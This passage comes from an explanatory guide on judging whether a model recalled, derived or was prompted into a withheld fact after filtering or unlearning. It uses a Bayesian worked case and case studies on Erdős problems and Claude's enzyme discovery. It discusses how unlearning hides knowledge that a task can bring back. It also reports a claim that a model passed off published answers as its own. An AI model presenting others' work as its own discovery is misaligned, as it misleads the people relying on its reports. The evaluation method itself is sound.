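If unlearning often hides knowledge, a recovered answer doesn't by itself show that the model derived it. The evidence for derivation is stronger for some algorithms than for others. Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing about Kadane's algorithm when answering the test questions and still rebuilt it in 96% of attempts, while more than a quarter of its answers about Dijkstra's algorithm revealed something. But even a model that reveals nothing in its answers may still have hidden knowledge that a programming task brings back.

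Control facts can help here too. The evaluator could train one copy of a model to suppress Kepler's law and another to suppress the year 1619, then give both the same number of attempts at problems that require the missing fact. The rate at which the year came back would show how often hidden knowledge resurfaces. If the law came back in 60% of attempts and the year in 5%, derivation would be a plausible explanation for much of the difference. The two facts would need to be about equally well hidden at the start, which the evaluator could check with the depth score. The full score requires a model that never saw the fact, which unlearning was meant to make unnecessary. However, Lee and colleagues found that a simpler version without that model ranked their 150 unlearned models in almost the same order.

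## Combining the evidence into a verdict

Each of these tests can mislead, and few evaluators have the access or money to run them all. Evaluators therefore need a way to combine a few imperfect results into a verdict.

### Which tests to run first

The tests that take the least effort usually come first. Which tests to run depends on whether the evaluator can only send prompts, or also has the model's weights, or has the training data as well.

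| Access | Tests, from cheapest to most expensive | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator, prompts only | Repeat the question; remove options, examples and tools; ask for each premise; add control facts; alter a premise; read the trace if the model shows one | Often, whether the prompt leaked the fact |
| Evaluator with the weights | Also switch reasoning off, cut or edit the trace, and suppress the fact by unlearning | Whether the answer depended on the written steps |
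| Developer with the data | Also search every dataset by wording and then by meaning, train small comparison models, and retrain at full size | Whether particular documents caused the answer |

Prompt checks come first, even for a developer who can search the training data. If an answer option gives away Kepler's law, the model's success isn't evidence that it derived or recalled the law, and the developer doesn't need to search the data to explain that success.

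The developer next searches for the exact wording. If the search finds the law in a few hundred documents, that is already good reason to filter again. Full retraining comes last. An outsider usually has to stop much earlier and judge which explanation is more likely.

### A worked case

Bayes' rule describes how a result should change the probability of an explanation:

P(explanation | result) = P(explanation) × P(result | explanation) / P(result).

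The first term on the right is the prior, the probability that the explanation is true before the test. The second is the likelihood, the probability of this result if the explanation is true. The evaluator multiplies the two for each explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a filtered model picks the correct form of Kepler's law from four options. Before any tests, the evaluator gives recall a probability of 0.5, derivation 0.3 and prompt leakage 0.2. Three tests follow, and the numbers are again only illustrative:

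| | Recall | Derivation | Prompt leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The search finds no duplicate of the law | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The model still answers correctly without the options | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The answer changes correctly with an altered premise | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Product of the column | 0.018 | 0.194 | 0.007 |
| Final probability | 8% | 89% | 3% |

The 0.2 for the search could come from planting statements of the law in a copy of the data and finding that the search misses a fifth of them. The search figure for derivation is 0.9 instead of 1 because the data may contain a copy of the law that the model never used. Leakage gets 0.4 for the altered premise because the new question may also leak its answer.

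After the search, the probabilities are 18% for recall, 49% for derivation and 33% for leakage. Removing the options changes them to 26%, 69% and 5%. Recall and derivation both become more likely because leakage becomes less likely, so the increase for recall is not evidence for recall over derivation.

Together, the three results are 18 times as likely under derivation as under recall. Someone who initially thought recall eight times as likely as derivation should now think derivation a little over twice as likely as recall. The evaluator should report the likelihoods separately from the priors, so that readers with different priors can redo the calculation.

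The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true. If luck or a mixture of causes is a serious possibility, it needs its own column.

### How far weak tests move the result

The 89% depends on how well the tests work. This is what happens when the evaluator replaces some of the likelihoods with less favourable ones:

| Change | Recall | Derivation | Prompt leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
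| None | 8% | 89% | 3% |
| The search misses 70% of surviving statements instead of 20% | 24% | 73% | 3% |
| A model that recalls the law handles the altered premise 60% of the time instead of 20% | 21% | 76% | 3% |
| Both of these | 48% | 50% | 2% |
| Half of all leaks are in the wording, where removing the options has no effect | 7% | 78% | 14% |

If the only weakness in the evidence is a poor search, derivation is still by far the more likely explanation. If the model can also rework a remembered law, the odds that it derived the fact are close to even. Both weaknesses are realistic when the search covered only exact wording and the model is strong.

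### Tests that share a flaw

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if, under each explanation, one result doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the evaluator runs three searches: one for exact phrases, one by meaning and one that starts from the model's answer. If each misses the surviving statement 20% of the time, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2³) only when their misses are independent.

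But all three searches may cover the same data. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the statement is in a fine-tuning set that nobody searched, and each search misses 6% of the statements in the data it does cover. Each search then fails about 20% of the time, as before, but all three fail together about 15% of the time, so the two extra searches hardly help. In the worked case, treating the searches as independent would lower the probability of recall to 0.4%, when it should be 6%.

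Different tests can also share a flaw. If a model remembers the complete textbook derivation of Kepler's law, it may write a valid trace, need that trace to reach the answer, follow an error that the evaluator inserts, and adapt to an altered premise. All four results look like evidence that the model derived the law, but recall could explain them all. Rereading the trace or altering another premise wouldn't reveal the recall, but a good data search or a comparison model might.

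For each new test, the evaluator should estimate how likely the result is given the explanation *and* the earlier results. If nobody can estimate that, it is safer to count a group of similar tests as one test.

### The cost of each mistake

A developer who wrongly concludes that the model derived the fact will leave the filter as it is and rely on screening the output. That may be enough for a model available only through the developer's servers, but if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the screening. The mistake also tends to stay hidden, because a developer who thinks filtering is futile has no reason to filter again and discover it.

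A wrong verdict of recall is easier to discover, because the next model trained on filtered data will still state the fact, but discovering it may take a full training run. In the meantime, users may be able to get the fact if the developer puts off output screening, expecting the next filter to solve the problem.

With leakage nearly ruled out, the developer should act on derivation if

P(derivation) / P(recall) > cost of wrongly declaring derivation / cost of wrongly declaring recall.

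The left side is about 11 in the worked case and about 3 with the weak search. A developer who considers the first mistake five times as bad as the second should therefore act as if the model derived the fact in the worked case, but filter again if the search was weak. For a hazardous fact in a model with public weights, a ratio of five may be too low. For a hosted model with reliable screening, the ratio could be below one, because another training run costs a lot and adds little protection.

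The same comparison shows when to stop testing. With odds of 11 to 1 and a threshold of 5 to 1, there is no point in running a test whose worst result is only twice as likely under recall, because it can't change the decision. A comparison run whose worst result is 20 times as likely under recall could reverse the decision, and is worth running if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the effort. If the developer plans to filter again and screen the output whatever the result, the evaluator can stop at once.

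### Three grades of verdict

A percentage can look more exact than the guesses behind it. Three grades are enough for most purposes:

- **Shown:** An experiment removed the suspected cause, and the correct answer disappeared with it. For leakage, this only takes a new prompt. For recall, models trained without the statements have to fail. For derivation, those models have to succeed, and models that also lack the premises have to fail.
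- **Supported:** One explanation has a probability of at least 80%, and it stays clearly ahead when the evaluator makes every doubtful likelihood less favourable. At least two tests with different weaknesses point to it.
- **Undetermined:** Anything else.

The 80% figure is a convention, and an evaluator can choose another before the tests begin. By this standard, the worked case supports derivation only if the evaluator has measured how much the search misses and how often models adapt laws they are known to have recalled. If those numbers were guesses, the row with both weaknesses applies, and the verdict is undetermined.

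Evaluators should also state whether each verdict covers one answer or a group of answers, because control facts can support a claim about a group even when the origin of each answer is unknown.

### The Erdős problems

When a company announces that its model has discovered something, the same three explanations apply. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left behind more than a thousand problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023 because it was hard to keep track of which had been solved or forgotten (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

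In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found references to published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had presented answers from the internet as its own. But Weil made the false claim of discovery, and by Bloom's account the model had pointed to the papers.

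This case was easy to settle because anyone could read the source papers. Such cases are harder to settle when a model writes out a solution without citing anything. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site still listed as open in December 2025. Of the 200 candidate solutions the team could grade, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

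The team then sorted the 13 by origin. For five problems, Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature. For three more, it wrote a correct solution, but people later found an earlier one in print. The remaining five solutions seemed to be new, though three covered only part of a problem. The count of new solutions had once been nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature more thoroughly. This search took longer than any other step, including checking the mathematics.

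Some of the earlier solutions would have been very hard to find by searching for the problem. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that it answered an Erdős question. Another problem closely resembled one from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The team read Aletheia's logs for the three rediscovered solutions and found no sign that it had copied them, but acknowledged that it might have absorbed them in pretraining, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Checking a proof by computer can't rule this out, because it only establishes that the solution is correct.

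The drop from nine to five suggests a high prior for an existing solution when a problem is obscure. Feng and colleagues even find it plausible that earlier solutions exist for all the obscure problems where nobody has found one yet. The prior should be much lower for a problem that many experts have worked on, because a published solution is less likely to have gone unnoticed. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, GPT-5.4 Pro responded to a single prompt by solving such a problem, on which leading mathematicians had failed.

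### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

A dispute over a biological discovery is harder to settle because the possible source is private. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours. They found a known type of enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

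Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team there had already found the same thing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. They hadn't published the work, but they had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information.

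Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding" but didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description implied.

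Mestre first worried that the model had recalled the withheld fact, but the explanation he prefers is closer to prompt leakage. In Anthropic's account, the model derived the fact from the DNA itself.

The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying. Both groups studied the same viruses, so two correct descriptions would agree whether or not one came from the other. A shared mistake or arbitrary choice would be much stronger evidence.

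Anthropic's best evidence is in its technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that an agent saw the pattern in the data, but the transcripts are less informative about why the agent looked there. An agent with a faint memory of the Copenhagen work, or a hint in its prompt, would also have opened the sequence and seen the repeats.

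Yoon and colleagues certainly guided part of the work by choosing the enzyme family for the agents to study. According to Bot Mutiny, the report says the search ran "without human intervention" and that, in a second phase, the researchers directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The disagreement is about how much the researchers' knowledge shaped the search before it began.

The complete initial prompt and the logs of all the agents would help most with that. If the prompt included instructions to look for repeats near these enzymes, or in the unusually large viruses that contain them, human guidance would explain much of the result. Logs of any earlier trial runs matter too, because researchers can steer a search by revising the prompt until they find something interesting.

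To test for recall, an independent auditor could search the training data for Mestre's drafts and the user conversations. The auditor could also question the exact model version that made the discovery, with its search tools switched off, about arbitrary details that appear only in the drafts, such as sample labels. These would work as control facts because nobody can derive them from DNA. The team's nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", is less suitable because newspapers have since printed it and a model could guess it from "jumbo phages", the name for the large viruses.

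To test derivation, the auditor could move the repeats next to a different enzyme in a copy of the DNA data and rerun the search with new agents and a neutral prompt. Agents that work from the data should report the new location. The auditor could also repeat the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen team first shared its work. This would show whether a model can find the system without that work, although an older model might fail because it is weaker.

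The public evidence supports the claim that an agent recognised the repeats in the DNA, though that evidence comes from Anthropic. It is undetermined how much human guidance contributed and whether the team's conversations had any influence. Anthropic's denial of that influence is specific enough for an auditor to check, and nobody has produced evidence against it. If Mestre's dates are right, his team found the system first, even if Claude later found it independently.

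### What a report should disclose

Feng and colleagues emphasised their full counts, including the 137 wrong solutions, on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. Someone who saw only the five apparently new solutions would have no idea how many attempts and how much checking they took. A report on a withheld fact needs the same openness. It should include:

- the exact model version, settings and prompts, including examples, tools and feedback
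- the number of questions and attempts, with the failures, and how the evaluator chose the cases in the report
- the premises that stayed in the training data, and whether the model knew each one
- the datasets that the evaluator searched, those that nobody searched, and the share of planted statements that the search found
- the priors and likelihoods, with a note on which are measurements and which are guesses
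- any tests that share data, a judge model or another likely flaw
- the access that the developer gave, and any results that it asked the evaluator to leave out
- the verdict for each claim, and the result that would change it

If the withheld fact is hazardous, the evaluator can't publish the prompts or traces that contain it. A second evaluator can check them in confidence, and the public report can still give the counts, the likelihoods and the verdict.
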